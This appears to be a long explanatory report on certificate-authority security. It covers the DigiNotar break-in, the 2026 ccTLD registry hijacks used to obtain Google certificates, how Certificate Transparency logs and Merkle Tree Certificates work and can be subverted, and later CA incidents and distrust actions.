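The intruder left a boastful message in a script on one CA server and put more boasts in the false certificates. One Persian phrase reportedly means "I will crack all encryption", but the investigators' findings don't support this. The intruder did crack passwords, but got the signatures by using the HSM much as DigiNotar's own software did. Some files for communicating with the HSM had suspicious dates, which may mean the intruder tried to use it directly, but the files' contents matched the manufacturer's originals.

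The script also contained a phrase that investigators had found after the March 2011 attack on another CA, Comodo. A self-described independent Iranian hacker had claimed responsibility for that attack. After the DigiNotar break-in, someone calling themselves ComodoHacker signed a program with the private key for the false Google certificate. This is strong evidence of a connection to the break-in, because a bystander could have copied the certificate but not its private key. It doesn't show that ComodoHacker worked alone or without a government's help.

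The investigators used the word "intruder" without implying one person or several. They found good evidence that the intruder was in Iran. On 24 July, somebody connected to a hijacked DigiNotar web server without the proxy that usually hid their address, then repeated the request through the proxy five seconds later. The exposed address belonged to a broadband subscriber in Iran and had also been used to test a false certificate for Yahoo. Fox-IT gave further details about the intruder's identity only to the authorities.

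### Six weeks without a public warning

DigiNotar had an automatic test that compared issued certificates with customer records. The test was not working when the intruder started issuing certificates. Staff repaired it on 19 July, and it immediately found certificates that no customer had ordered.

By Prins's count, DigiNotar revoked 128 certificates that day, 129 on 21 July and 75 on 27 July. It also hired an outside security company. But the CA software no longer had a record of one Google certificate, so DigiNotar didn't know to revoke it.

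By the end of July, DigiNotar's staff believed they had contained the break-in, which is the only explanation Hoogstraaten and colleagues give for the company's behaviour. Fear of losing customers is another plausible motive, since a CA's business depends on trust, but the investigation didn't establish it. Even if the staff's belief was sincere, it was a poor reason for silence. On 28 July, the company discovered that someone in Iran had been checking whether a false certificate was still valid. A public warning then would have given browser makers a week to act before the large-scale interception began.

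From 4 August, someone redirected large numbers of Iranian internet users from Google to impostor sites that presented the missing certificate. The investigators thought the most likely method was flooding DNS servers with forged answers, an attack that DNSSEC is meant to prevent.

Many browsers checked with DigiNotar's status server whether the certificate was still valid. The server returned "good" 654,313 times, to 298,140 different IP addresses. It had no record of the certificate, but the normal procedure was to return "good" for any certificate the CA had not revoked. About 95% of the requests came from Iran, and many of the others came through services that hide a user's location. The number of victims is uncertain because people can share an address or use several.

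Chrome, unlike most software, ran an extra check on Google's own certificates. On 28 August, a Gmail user in Iran posted Chrome's warning on a Google support forum. The German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar the next day. Because the original record was missing, DigiNotar had to create another certificate with the same serial number before it could revoke the false one. On 1 September it changed the status server to reject every certificate it didn't recognise.

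If the attackers had chosen a site that Chrome didn't specially protect, they could probably have continued longer. Browser makers later made detection depend less on luck by requiring CAs to publish certificates in public logs.

### The Dutch state takes control

On 3 September, the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar and took over its operations. Most browser makers that still trusted the company then stopped doing so. DigiNotar reported the break-in to the police on 5 September, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September.

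The investigators had no proof that the intruder had issued false government certificates, but couldn't rule it out. The intruder had entered the server that issued government certificates, which held two unexplained serial numbers. The intruder might also have been able to make false certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. Revoking only the known false certificates would therefore not have been enough.

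But the government couldn't revoke everything at once without disrupting its own services. A government that depends on one CA may have to keep using certificates that it has told everyone else to distrust. DigiNotar's government certificates remained unrevoked until 28 September, more than three weeks after the state had withdrawn its trust. The tax administration kept its certificates even longer, with extra precautions. The investigators couldn't copy the disks of two systems because the tax and customs service couldn't do without those systems.

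### Changing what the CA sees

An attacker can also get a certificate without breaking into the CA, by passing its check on who controls a domain. Google explains that the CA typically gives the applicant a random value to put in a DNS record and then looks for it there. Anyone who can change the domain's DNS records can pass this test.

In September 2026, attackers compromised the national domains of Ghana (.gh), Sierra Leone (.sl) and American Samoa (.as). They changed DNS records and obtained certificates for several Google domains and other organisations, according to Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026). Google's own systems were not involved, and Google had no reason to think the CAs had done anything wrong.

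The attacks took place before 6 October, when Google published its account of them. The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) lists 12 false certificates for Google and YouTube names. Let's Encrypt issued 11, and another CA, ZeroSSL, issued one.

| National domain | Date first logged | Google and YouTube certificates | Date revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
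| .gh | 22 September | 2 | 26 September |
| .sl | 25 September | 6 | One on 26 September, five on 1 October |
| .as | 27 September | 4 | 1 October |

Google said it had learned of the hijacks "last week", which would mean the week starting 28 September. But CAs had revoked three of the certificates by 26 September, so someone had apparently noticed a problem before the attackers reached American Samoa. The CAs took between about 34 hours and more than six and a half days to revoke each of the 12 certificates after it appeared in the logs.

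Chrome blocked the certificates for Google's domains. Google then searched the public logs, found certificates for other organisations the attackers had targeted, and blocked those too. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* cites a count of 32 certificates by the news site iTnews. For each national domain, the attackers got most of the certificates within about 90 minutes. Fadda (2026) reports in *Certificati veri per domini falsi* that Google couldn't guarantee it had found every victim, so there may be more certificates.

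Control of the DNS records let the attackers both obtain the certificate and direct visitors to an impostor site, which DigiNotar's intruder had needed to do separately. If the national registry later restored the correct records, the attackers would still have the certificate and could use it against anyone whose traffic they could redirect another way.

The damage was easier to contain than at DigiNotar. Let's Encrypt's systems worked properly and its records were reliable, so it could revoke the false certificates without affecting its other customers. Browser makers had no reason to remove its root.

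This kind of attack was already known. In November 2017, *tg Certificates Issued by Let's Encrypt* (Cater, 2017) drew attention to certificates for google.tg and other names in Togo's national domain, apparently the result of problems at the registry. In September 2024, researchers showed that someone who took over an abandoned address for the .mobi registry's contact database could mislead CAs that looked up domain owners there. GlobalSign stopped issuing .mobi certificates about five hours after a journalist asked about the problem, according to the timeline it gave Mozilla.

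### Stronger checks and their limits

Since 15 March 2025, CAs have had to check a domain from several places on the internet. Google describes this as an effective defence against attackers who misdirect traffic between a CA and the domain it is checking. It doesn't help when the attacker has changed the domain's official records, because the CA then gets the same false answer from every place.

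CAs must also check DNSSEC signatures where a domain has them. In April 2026, attackers changed the DNS settings of eth.limo, a service for cryptocurrency users. According to *Work at the CA/Browser Forum (DNSSEC Ballot SC-085v2) Directly Mitigating an Attack*, resolvers that checked DNSSEC rejected the false records because the attackers didn't have eth.limo's signing key. The company credited the CAs' checks with preventing a false certificate.

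DNSSEC is less useful against someone who controls the registry above the domain. The registry publishes the record that identifies the domain's key, so whoever controls it can substitute their own key. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* points out that such a change may be conspicuous, because resolvers keep copies of the old record and an owner who checks regularly could notice the new one. But the owner would have to notice quickly if the attacker needed only 90 minutes.

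Google also advises domain owners to publish a CAA record, which lists the CAs that may issue certificates for the domain. A CAA record would probably not have stopped the September attacks, because it is stored in the DNS, where the attackers could have removed or changed it. It is more useful against someone who can deceive one CA but can't alter the domain's records.

### What splitting the keys would have changed

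As far as anyone knows, nobody copied or lost a CA's private key in either case. Splitting a key among more holders than are needed to use it mainly protects against copying and loss.

The intruder used DigiNotar's issuing keys without authorisation. Dividing those keys between two of its CA servers would not have prevented this, because the intruder controlled both and could have made each provide its part of the signature. A second signing machine with different administrators and its own login system would have been much harder to get past, provided that it checked each request against the customer records before signing. DigiNotar already had software for this check but ran it only after issuing certificates. The records would also have needed separate protection, because they were on the office network, which the intruder had entered first.

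The CAs in the September attacks signed false statements in good faith. If Let's Encrypt had used five independent signing machines, all five would have found the attackers' value in the DNS and approved the certificate. To detect the fraud, the machines would have needed to check other evidence.

A second signer could check a domain's past certificates. In the records that The Hacker News examined, all the other certificates for google.com.gh, google.sl and google.as came from Google's own CA, so a second signer could have treated the sudden change as suspicious and waited a day before checking again. But website owners have good reasons to change CAs, sometimes in a hurry, as eMudhra's customers had to a month later. A delay long enough to stop a hijacker could also keep an honest owner's website offline.

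## How Certificate Transparency makes issuance public

DigiNotar's false Google certificate stayed hidden for seven weeks because outsiders could not see what a CA had signed. Two years later, three Google engineers described in *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) how public logs could expose such certificates to domain owners.

### One certificate's route into the logs

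When the owner of example.com asks a CA for a certificate, the CA first signs a precertificate and submits it to the logs, because the final certificate must include proof of logging. The precertificate has the same contents as the final certificate, except that in place of the proof it has a marker that makes browsers reject it, so nobody can use it to run a website.

The CA sends the precertificate to several logs, along with the certificates that connect it to a root. Each log checks that the chain ends at a root it accepts, which keeps out junk and ensures a CA is answerable for every entry. Laurie and colleagues treat a wrong precertificate as seriously as a wrong certificate, even if the CA never issues the final certificate.

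Each log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed period. Apple allows at most 24 hours. The CA puts the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and sends it to the owner, whose web server needs no new software.

When somebody visits the site, the browser checks the CA's signature, then checks the SCTs using the public keys of logs that its maker has approved. It doesn't contact the logs, which would slow the connection and show the log operators which sites people visit. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* normally requires SCTs from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days, and from three for a longer one. At least two of the logs must have different operators.

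Programs called monitors download every new log entry and look for particular domains. If a domain's owner, or a company they pay to watch the logs, finds a certificate that nobody ordered, they can ask the CA to revoke it. After the hijacks of September 2026, in which the attackers chose little-used names such as google.as, Google urged owners to monitor all their domains.

### Why certificate authorities take part

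CAs have little to gain from publishing their own mistakes, but they log their certificates because customers need ones that work in Chrome, Firefox and Apple's software, which all reject certificates without SCTs. According to DigiCert, a large American CA, Google introduced its requirement in 2015 for certificates that also confirm an organisation's legal identity, and extended it to the other types in April 2018. Google's logging policy doesn't count an unlogged certificate as mis-issuance, but Chrome won't accept it.

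This left CAs free to issue unlogged certificates for machines that don't use browsers. Chrome's root program requires CAs to log all their website certificates from 15 June 2026, but an intruder who controls a CA's signing system can ignore the rule. Many programs would accept the unlogged certificates, including curl and programs written in Python or Java, which don't normally check for SCTs.

Browsers also make exceptions. Chrome applies the check only to roots in its default store (DeBlasio, 2026, *Change to Chrome's CT policy*), so companies can run private CAs for their own staff without publishing anything. According to Tong (2026, *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple’s CT Policy*), Chrome and Firefox also stop checking if they go 70 days without a fresh list of approved logs. Otherwise, an outdated browser would reject more and more websites as CAs moved to logs that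 weren't on its list.

Some app developers added the check by copying Chrome's list, then failed to keep the copy up to date. Google's *Certificate Transparency* offers them two "mimics" as a last resort. These are imitation logs that record nothing. Anyone can download the mimics' private keys and produce the SCTs an old app needs. The app keeps working, but its check no longer shows that anybody has published the certificate.

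### A hash tree of eight certificates

An SCT is only a promise, and the operator of an ordinary database could quietly delete an entry later. Logs therefore store entries in a hash tree (Merkle tree), which lets an operator prove that an entry is present and that earlier entries haven't changed.

Suppose a log contains eight certificates. It hashes each one, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left:

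| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Single certificates | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |
| Pairs | h12 (from h1 and h2), h34, h56, h78 |
| Fours | h1234 (from h12 and h34), h5678 |
| Top | The hash of h1234 and h5678 |

The log signs the top hash together with the time and the number of entries. Changing one letter of certificate 3 would change h3, h34, h1234 and the top hash. Before hashing, the log puts one byte in front of each certificate and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a certificate.

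To prove that certificate 3 is in the tree, the log supplies three hashes:

- h4
- h12
- h5678

The person checking calculates h3 from the certificate. They combine h3 with h4 to get h34, then h12 with h34 to get h1234, then h1234 with h5678 to get the top hash. If it matches the top hash the log signed, the certificate is in the tree. They don't need to see any of the other seven certificates.

Now suppose a monitor saved the top hash when the log had only six certificates. That hash came from h1234 and h56. To prove that the present tree only adds to the old one, the log again supplies three hashes:

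- h1234
- h56
- h78

The monitor combines h1234 with h56 and checks that the result is the top hash it saved. It then combines h56 with h78 to get h5678, and h1234 with that to get the new top hash. Both calculations use the same h1234 and h56, so the first six certificates must be the same and in the same order. If the log had altered or removed one, it could not find hashes that satisfied both calculations.

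These proofs stay small because doubling the log adds only one level to the tree. Proving that a certificate is in a log of n entries takes at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. For a billion entries, that is 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. Proving that the log has only added entries, without changing or removing earlier ones, takes at most one hash more than that, or 992 bytes. A list of all billion certificate hashes would take 32 gigabytes.

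### What a dishonest log could do

The browser sees only the promise, so these proofs help only if somebody else asks for them.

A dishonest log operator could delay an entry. Even within Apple's rules, a log can take 24 hours to publish a certificate, so an attacker could have a day to collect passwords before any monitor can notice.

The operator could also issue an SCT and never add the entry. After the deadline, anyone with the SCT can request proof that the certificate is in the tree, and a log that can't provide it has broken a signed promise. But the victim is the person most likely to have the SCT, and the victim's browser normally doesn't request this proof.

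In a more elaborate trick, the log operator keeps two trees, one with the false certificate and one without it, and shows the first to the victim and the second to the monitors. Both trees pass every test. The operator can never merge them, because no proof can connect a tree that contains the certificate to a later one that doesn't, and so must keep track of who has seen which tree for as long as the log exists. Anyone who compares the two trees can use the operator's signatures to prove the deception.

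Someone who obtained a log's private key could make the same false promises without the operator's help. Laurie and colleagues allow logs to sign with either P-256 or RSA, so the doubts about P-256 affect logs as well as CAs. Google set a deadline in December 2026 for replacing CAs' P-256 keys but didn't mention logs' keys. Replacing the CA keys is more urgent, since a forged SCT is useless without a certificate from a trusted CA. But an intruder like DigiNotar's, who could already get certificates signed, could use forged SCTs to hide them.

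| Defence | How it works | In use? |
|---|---|---|
| Several logs | Browsers demand SCTs from different operators | Yes |
| Full monitors | They download every entry and rebuild the tree | Yes |
| SCT auditing | The browser's maker checks whether logs kept the promises its users received | Yes, in Chrome |
| Gossip | Browsers and monitors exchange signed top hashes to find conflicting trees | Not in major browsers |
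| Witness co-signing | Independent organisations sign a top hash after checking that it extends the last one | Browsers don't require it for today's certificates |

Because of the first defence, an attacker who wants to hide a certificate from the public needs the help or the keys of two log operators, as well as a CA's signature. Chrome has also audited SCTs since March 2021 (Ristić, 2022, *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*).

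Laurie and colleagues expected gossip to expose logs that show different trees to different users, but left the details to a later document that never became a standard. Gossip is hard to do well because browsers that report what they have seen may reveal their users' browsing, and an attacker who controls a victim's connection can block the reports. Witnesses avoid both problems by signing each log's top hash beforehand, so the browser can check their signatures without contacting anyone. A witness needs to store little more than the latest top hash of each log.

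### Many logs, few operators

ctlogs.dev's *Certificate Transparency Search* covers 84 active logs. Together with older ones that no longer accept entries, they contain 127.4 billion entries for 30.1 billion certificates, so an average certificate appears about four times.

There are far fewer operators than logs, because each operator usually runs several logs for certificates that expire in different periods. Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026* names Google, Let's Encrypt, Cloudflare and DigiCert, and a few other organisations also run logs. Google, Let's Encrypt and DigiCert are also CAs. Chrome's rule requires two operators but doesn't require both to be independent of the CA, so a dishonest CA with its own log would need only one accomplice.

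Google also decides which logs Chrome accepts. Chrome at first required every certificate to have an SCT from a Google log, because there were so few log operators. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) announced that certificates issued from 15 April 2022 would instead need SCTs from two distinct operators. Hiding a certificate from the public used to require compromising Google, but now compromising any two approved operators is enough. The change made the web less dependent on one company, and SCT auditing makes up for at least part of the lost protection.

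### Names that everyone can read

The logs also publish information that website owners might prefer to keep private. A certificate for vpn-test.example.com shows that this machine exists, and one for an unannounced product can reveal the product's name before launch. Anyone can type a domain into ctlogs.dev and get a list of the names that CAs have certified under it. The site has 6.8 billion names, including many no longer in the DNS, with the dates each first and last appeared.

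An owner can hide individual names by getting one certificate for *.example.com, which covers them all. But if several machines share the private key for that certificate, an attacker who breaks into one can impersonate the others. A private CA avoids publication, but every device that uses it needs the company's own root. Before June 2026, an owner could also ask a public CA for an unlogged certificate if no browser had to accept it, but Chrome's new rule has removed that option.

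Disclosing names in public certificate logs seems acceptable for public websites, because their names are public anyway. It is harder to justify for internal machines, because an intruder can use their names to decide where to start.

### Logs made of fixed files

The original logs worked like databases. A monitor could request any range of entries or a proof about any certificate, and the server had to compute each response. The IETF, the internet's main standards body, formally replaced the 2013 design with *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), but the logs that browsers accept continued to follow the older design.

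Cutting the tree into fixed files, called tiles, did catch on. A full tile contains 256 hashes and never changes, so ordinary file storage can hold it and other servers can keep copies. Monitors download the tiles and compute the proofs themselves. In a log of a billion entries, the hashes for one proof come from at most four tiles of eight kilobytes each. This is more data than the 960-byte proof, but the log operator doesn't need to run a database to serve readers.

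These static logs can also eliminate the delay before publication. In the discussion following DeBlasio (2025), *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, Luke Valenta noted that each SCT must include the entry's position in the log. The log therefore has to assign the certificate a position before it can return the SCT to the CA.

Chrome started accepting static logs in 2025 but still required at least one SCT from a log of the older type. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, gives three reasons: several of the new logs might fail at once because their software was untested, some monitors couldn't read them yet, and Chrome wanted operators to keep the older logs running. By November 2025, Chrome had approved static logs from three operators, who used two different programs between them. DeBlasio proposed dropping the requirement, and Chrome's current policy no longer contains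 it. Both of a certificate's SCTs can now come from logs that run the same program, so a single software flaw could affect both despite their different operators.

### Certificates that are log entries

Quantum-resistant signatures would make the present system much more cumbersome. Engineers from Google, Apple, Cloudflare and Geomys calculate in *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) that one CA signature and two SCTs would take 7,260 bytes with the smallest version of ML-DSA. Today's signatures can be as short as 64 bytes each. Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026) reports that simply switching to the larger signatures would break roughly 5% of connections on real networks.

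Benjamin and colleagues propose making logging part of issuance. The CA checks the applicant as before, then adds the certificate's details to its own hash tree and signs the top hash. That signature certifies everything in the tree. Other organisations, called cosigners, check the tree and add their signatures. The website's certificate consists of the details, the cosigners' signatures and a proof that the details are in the tree.

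A cosigner can be a witness, which checks only that the tree has grown without altering earlier entries, or a mirror, which also keeps and publishes a full copy. If a CA hides an entry from an honest mirror, the mirror can't update its copy and won't sign, so a browser that requires that mirror's signature will reject the certificate. The CA could still show different trees to different cosigners, so monitors have to compare the trees that each cosigner has signed.

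The design also has a shorter certificate for browsers that are up to date. The browser's maker checks the cosigners' signatures in advance and sends the browser the top hashes of large sections of the tree. The website then needs to send only a proof. The following sizes assume the smallest ML-DSA signatures and a proof of 20 hashes, enough for a section of about a million certificates:

| Arrangement | Size of signatures and proof |
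|---|---|
| Present design, with one CA signature and two SCTs | 7,260 bytes |
| Merkle Tree Certificate with two signatures | 5,480 bytes |
| Merkle Tree Certificate with three signatures | 7,900 bytes |
| Merkle Tree Certificate for an up-to-date browser | 640 bytes |

Browser makers must trade certificate size against the number of outsiders who check each CA. In Chrome's tests, the longer certificates need at least two signatures, one from the CA and one from a mirror (Clements, 2026, *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*). A dishonest CA would therefore need help from only one dishonest mirror, whereas today it needs help from two log operators, or one if it runs a log itself. Apple requires three signatures, according to Ivezic (2026) in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*. If the CA's own signature counts as one of the three, Apple's rule would restore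 the number of outsiders to two. Most of the size saving comes from the short certificates, so Chrome could add a third signature to the long ones and keep most of the saving.

CAs would also sign much less often, once for each new version of the tree instead of once for each certificate. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a later draft of the same proposal, notes that this could allow more secure ways of storing the key. For example, a CA might divide its issuing key among several machines and use a threshold signature, which would be too slow for some CAs to do for every certificate.

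The new logs would contain less evidence in some respects. They would store a hash of each website's public key instead of the key itself, so researchers looking for weak keys would have to collect the keys separately. CAs and mirrors could delete expired entries. Under Chrome's test rules, an entry must stay available for at least 14 days after its certificate expires, so the record of a seven-day certificate could disappear three weeks after the CA issued it. Fina's unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1 went unnoticed for much longer than that. Independent archives could keep the records, but no rule would require anyone to run one.

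A CA could also damage its own log by accident. If it lost data and rebuilt the tree incorrectly, honest cosigners would refuse to sign. The proposal therefore lets a CA start a new log while it investigates, so websites can still get certificates.

Google has committed Chrome to this approach. Its *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) says that Chrome has no immediate plan to accept quantum-resistant versions of traditional website certificates. In Chrome's first experiment, with Cloudflare, each new certificate was backed by a conventional one. The experiment had no outside witnesses or mirrors, according to transparency.dev, so it couldn't test how well they would catch a dishonest CA.

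Let's Encrypt chose Merkle Tree Certificates in June 2026. In *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), Cloudflare announced a new CA that will issue them. In December, Google said it was working with CAs to make the certificates available "very early next year". The standard is still a draft, last revised on 1 November, according to the IETF's *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants)*.

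Google plans to start with organisations that already run logs for Chrome and to admit other CAs from the third quarter of 2027. This is a sensible way to find experienced operators, but it gives an early advantage to the companies that already dominate logging. Feisty Duck's *Web PKI Reimagined with Merkle Tree Certificates* also warns that the web will have to maintain two issuance systems. As long as browsers accept both kinds of certificate, an attacker can choose whichever is easier to forge. Google therefore plans to let websites tell Chrome to accept only the quantum-resistant kind.

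## What Certificate Transparency has caught and missed

Certificate Transparency (CT) has been in use for more than ten years. Its public logs have exposed careless issuance at one of the largest CAs, but false certificates have also been in the logs for well over a year before anyone complained.

### Symantec's test certificates

On 14 September 2015, Thawte, a CA owned by the American security company Symantec, signed a precertificate for google.com without Google's knowledge. Google found it in the logs within days. Symantec dismissed several employees, who it said had been testing the company's systems.

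Symantec first reported 23 such test certificates, affecting five organisations. Google's engineers found more by searching the logs for a few minutes. Symantec looked again and found another 164 for 76 domains, and 2,458 for unregistered domains. Without the logs, outsiders could not have checked the figure of 23. Google then required Symantec to log every new certificate from 1 June 2016.

In January 2017, Andrew Ayer, founder of the monitoring company SSLMate, found further suspicious Symantec certificates in the logs, including some for example.com. Follow-up questions revealed that Symantec had let other companies check applicants and had supervised them poorly. Google said this cast doubt on at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec replied that only 127 were wrong and that they had harmed nobody. Both figures could be right, because Google counted certificates whose checks it could no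 longer rely on, while Symantec counted proven errors.

The logs gave outsiders a reason to ask about the supervision, but no log could have shown that it was poor, since a certificate looks the same whether or not anyone checked the applicant properly.

Google removed Symantec's roots gradually to give websites time to switch. In April 2018, Chrome stopped accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, when the logging requirement began. It rejected the rest in October 2018, three years after the precertificate for google.com. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert.

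### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

CT worked less well against the twelve test certificates that the Croatian CA Fina issued for 1.1.1.1, Cloudflare's public DNS service. Fina revoked five within 33 minutes, but the other seven stayed valid for nine days to more than three months. On 6 November 2024 it revoked three within five minutes of each other, which suggests somebody there had noticed a problem, but it issued another six by the following August.

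Cloudflare runs CT logs and a monitor that warns its customers about unexpected certificates. Cloudflare gives three reasons why its own alarms failed:

- The monitor didn't send alerts about certificates for numeric addresses such as 1.1.1.1.
- Cloudflare has too many names and certificates for staff to check every alert by hand, and its filters weren't good enough.
- Because there were so many irrelevant alerts, Cloudflare hadn't turned them on for all its domains.

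The first public report appeared on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate. Cloudflare then received two reports through its programme for security researchers, but staff misjudged both. A message to a public mailing list on 3 September finally reached the right team, which replied 34 minutes later. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina had revoked the last of them by the next morning.

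Once the right people knew, they needed less than a day. But reports from outsiders can easily be delayed. When Sectigo reported eMudhra's faulty revocation lists in 2025, an email quarantine held up the company's response, according to Mozilla Bugzilla.

Fina's certificates put fairly few users at risk. Of the major root stores, only Microsoft's included Fina, so the certificates mainly endangered Windows software that made encrypted DNS queries directly to 1.1.1.1. Chrome and Firefox normally connect to the service by name, and Fina's certificates didn't cover that name. About 60% of the queries that reached 1.1.1.1 weren't encrypted, so an attacker on the network path could already change the answers without a certificate.

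Fina told Cloudflare that it had kept the private keys under its own control and destroyed them before revoking the certificates. Cloudflare couldn't verify this.

Cloudflare called the discovery lucky. Most DNS software doesn't require signed certificate timestamps (SCTs), so the certificates would still have worked if Fina had never logged them. Fina's explanation seemed to treat publishing the certificates as part of the error, although they were found only because they were published.

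### What an empty log proves

eMudhra's weak keys were exposed for 17 months, yet the logs hold no website certificates signed with them. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* concludes that attackers could not have deceived Chrome, Firefox, Edge or Safari.

That conclusion is sound for up-to-date browsers, because a forger would have needed log operators' help or keys to avoid leaving a record.

The lack of forged certificates in the logs is almost no evidence that none were used against software that accepts unlogged certificates, such as curl, because a forger had good reason to avoid the logs. Helme gives the example of installers that download a script and run it without checking a signature. An attacker with a forged certificate and control of the connection could replace the script with their own. Automated build systems are another attractive target because they often hold the keys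 to other systems. Two of the weak keys could also sign certificates for software publishers, which CAs don't have to log.

Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) looked for attempted exploitation more directly. Cloudflare counted about 22,000 attempted connections using the weak keys in one week, according to a summary, AiSeek's *Cloudflare logged about 22,000 TLS handshake attempts using eight weak eMudhra keys* (2026). In about 160 of them, the certificate was for a different name from the one requested. Some of the traffic may have been harmless, because the incident website runs test servers with such certificates so people can check their software. The count also appears to date from after the disclosure, in which case it does not cover the previous 17 months, when an attacker would have had the keys to themselves.

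Public records are better evidence of whether other CAs have made the same mistake. Many people have searched for similarly weak keys since October, and by early December Hanno knew of no others in real use.

### How much monitors find

Few domain owners could read the logs themselves. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that CAs and others added about 15 million records a day in 2022, up from 6 million in 2018. Most owners who watch the logs therefore rely on someone else's monitor.

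Sun and colleagues tested the six monitors that then offered a search service. They searched each monitor for all current certificates for the same domains, combined the results, and looked for certificates that some monitors returned and others did not. A 52-day trial in early 2020 covered 4,000 randomly chosen domains. The trial and follow-up experiments together covered about 6,000 domains and 8.26 million certificates, and uncovered 14 likely flaws.

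One monitor, run by the CA Entrust, distinguished between capital and small letters. A search for www.facebook.com would have missed a false certificate for WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm, even though browsers treat the two names as the same. An attacker who knew about this flaw could have logged a certificate and still hidden it from that monitor's users. The test would not have revealed a certificate that all six monitors missed, and the monitors may have changed considerably since 2020.

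Sun and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which monitors left out between 12.6% and 52.3% of the relevant certificates. These figures are doubtful. Kimura (2023) asked about them on a CT mailing list, in *Reliability of Monitors*, and Ayer replied that the researchers had misused his company's monitor, Cert Spotter. He said they had read only the first page of long results, and had counted as missing some certificates that browsers wouldn't accept anyway. He also said they could not name any properly logged certificate that Cert Spotter lacked. Ayer has a commercial interest, but his objections are specific. They don't affect the finding about capital letters.

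Monitors can also fall behind. *Problems monitoring Yeti2025* (Stradling, 2025) reports that crt.sh, a free search site run by Sectigo, had a backlog of about 90 million entries from one log in April 2025. The log was limiting how fast crt.sh could download entries. Cert Spotter had no backlog for the same log. If a false certificate had been among those 90 million entries, someone who checked only crt.sh could have missed it. Cloudflare's team relied on crt.sh when it investigated Fina.

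A monitor might also hide a certificate deliberately, and its customers couldn't tell whether it was doing so or simply had nothing to report. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) proposes that monitors issue a receipt for every certificate they receive. If a false certificate was discovered later, the domain owner could use the receipt to prove that the monitor had seen it and not reported it. Browsers could refuse certificates without receipts, but this would probably add data to each connection when engineers are trying to make certificates smaller.

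There seems to be no published count of how many domain owners use a monitor. Cloudflare wasn't watching 1.1.1.1 despite having more expertise and better tools than almost any other owner, so most small organisations probably don't watch their domains carefully.

### When the logs themselves fail

Log operators have broken their promises too, apparently always by accident. In 2016, Google's Aviator log took more than the permitted 24 hours to publish some entries, and Google stopped adding to it. In May 2020, DigiCert retired a log after attackers used a flaw in its server management software to reach the machine that held the log's signing key.

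In June 2021, a single wrong bit corrupted another DigiCert log, Yeti2022. One stored hash no longer matched its certificate, and the log had already signed a top hash that included the error. Correcting the entry would have contradicted that signature, just as secretly altering it would. The only repair would have been to find a certificate that produced the wrong hash, which is practically impossible, so DigiCert had to stop using the log.

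These failures did little damage to websites because certificates carry SCTs from more than one log. CAs' mistakes in using the logs have caused more trouble. *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025) reports that, within about a week in December 2025, 16 CAs mishandled a switch to new logs. Some or all of the main browsers rejected the resulting certificates, so visitors got a security warning even though nobody had attacked the site.

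### Distrust as a sanction

CT puts pressure on CAs because root programs can act on what it reveals, and few customers would buy certificates that don't work in Chrome.

Root programs can also impose lighter sanctions than removal. In 2014, after an Indian government agency issued false certificates, Google announced that Chrome would accept certificates under the government's roots for only seven domains, according to DigiCert (2014). More recently, Google has usually kept a CA's existing certificates working and rejected new ones:

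| CA | Reason | What Chrome did |
|---|---|---|
| Symantec | False test certificates and poor supervision | Rejected older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October 2018 |
| Entrust | Years of broken rules and promises | Rejected certificates logged after a date in November 2024 |
| Chunghwa Telecom (Taiwan) and Netlock (Hungary) | Repeated failures to follow the rules | Rejected certificates logged after July 2025 |
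| eMudhra | Guessable keys, then unconvincing answers | Removed one root and rejected certificates under the other if logged after 16 November 2026 |

Entrust lost browsers' trust for breaking certificate rules, not because of a break-in or a stolen key. In early 2024, it found that about 26,000 of its certificates lacked a required web address. The omission endangered nobody, but CAs must revoke such certificates within days, and Entrust delayed to avoid disrupting its customers. In June 2024, Google announced that it would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing six years of similar failures and unkept promises to improve. Mozilla and Apple also stopped trusting new Entrust certificates, and Entrust sold its certificate business to Sectigo in 2025.

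The logs make this gradual kind of distrust easier to enforce. A CA writes the issue date on its own certificates and can lie about it, as the Chinese CA WoSign did to avoid a ban on new certificates that used a weak hash function, which began in January 2016. The date in an SCT comes from the log. Under the rule that the Chrome Root Program announced for eMudhra, Chrome uses the date of the earliest SCT, so a CA would need help from at least one log operator to backdate a certificate.

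Distrusting a certificate authority also hurts bystanders. When Mozilla removed eMudhra's root, Jackson warned in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that users of other software that relies on Mozilla's list would be unable to reach some servers. Complaints listed on Mozilla Bugzilla show that two Indian government websites stopped loading, including the one where small businesses register.

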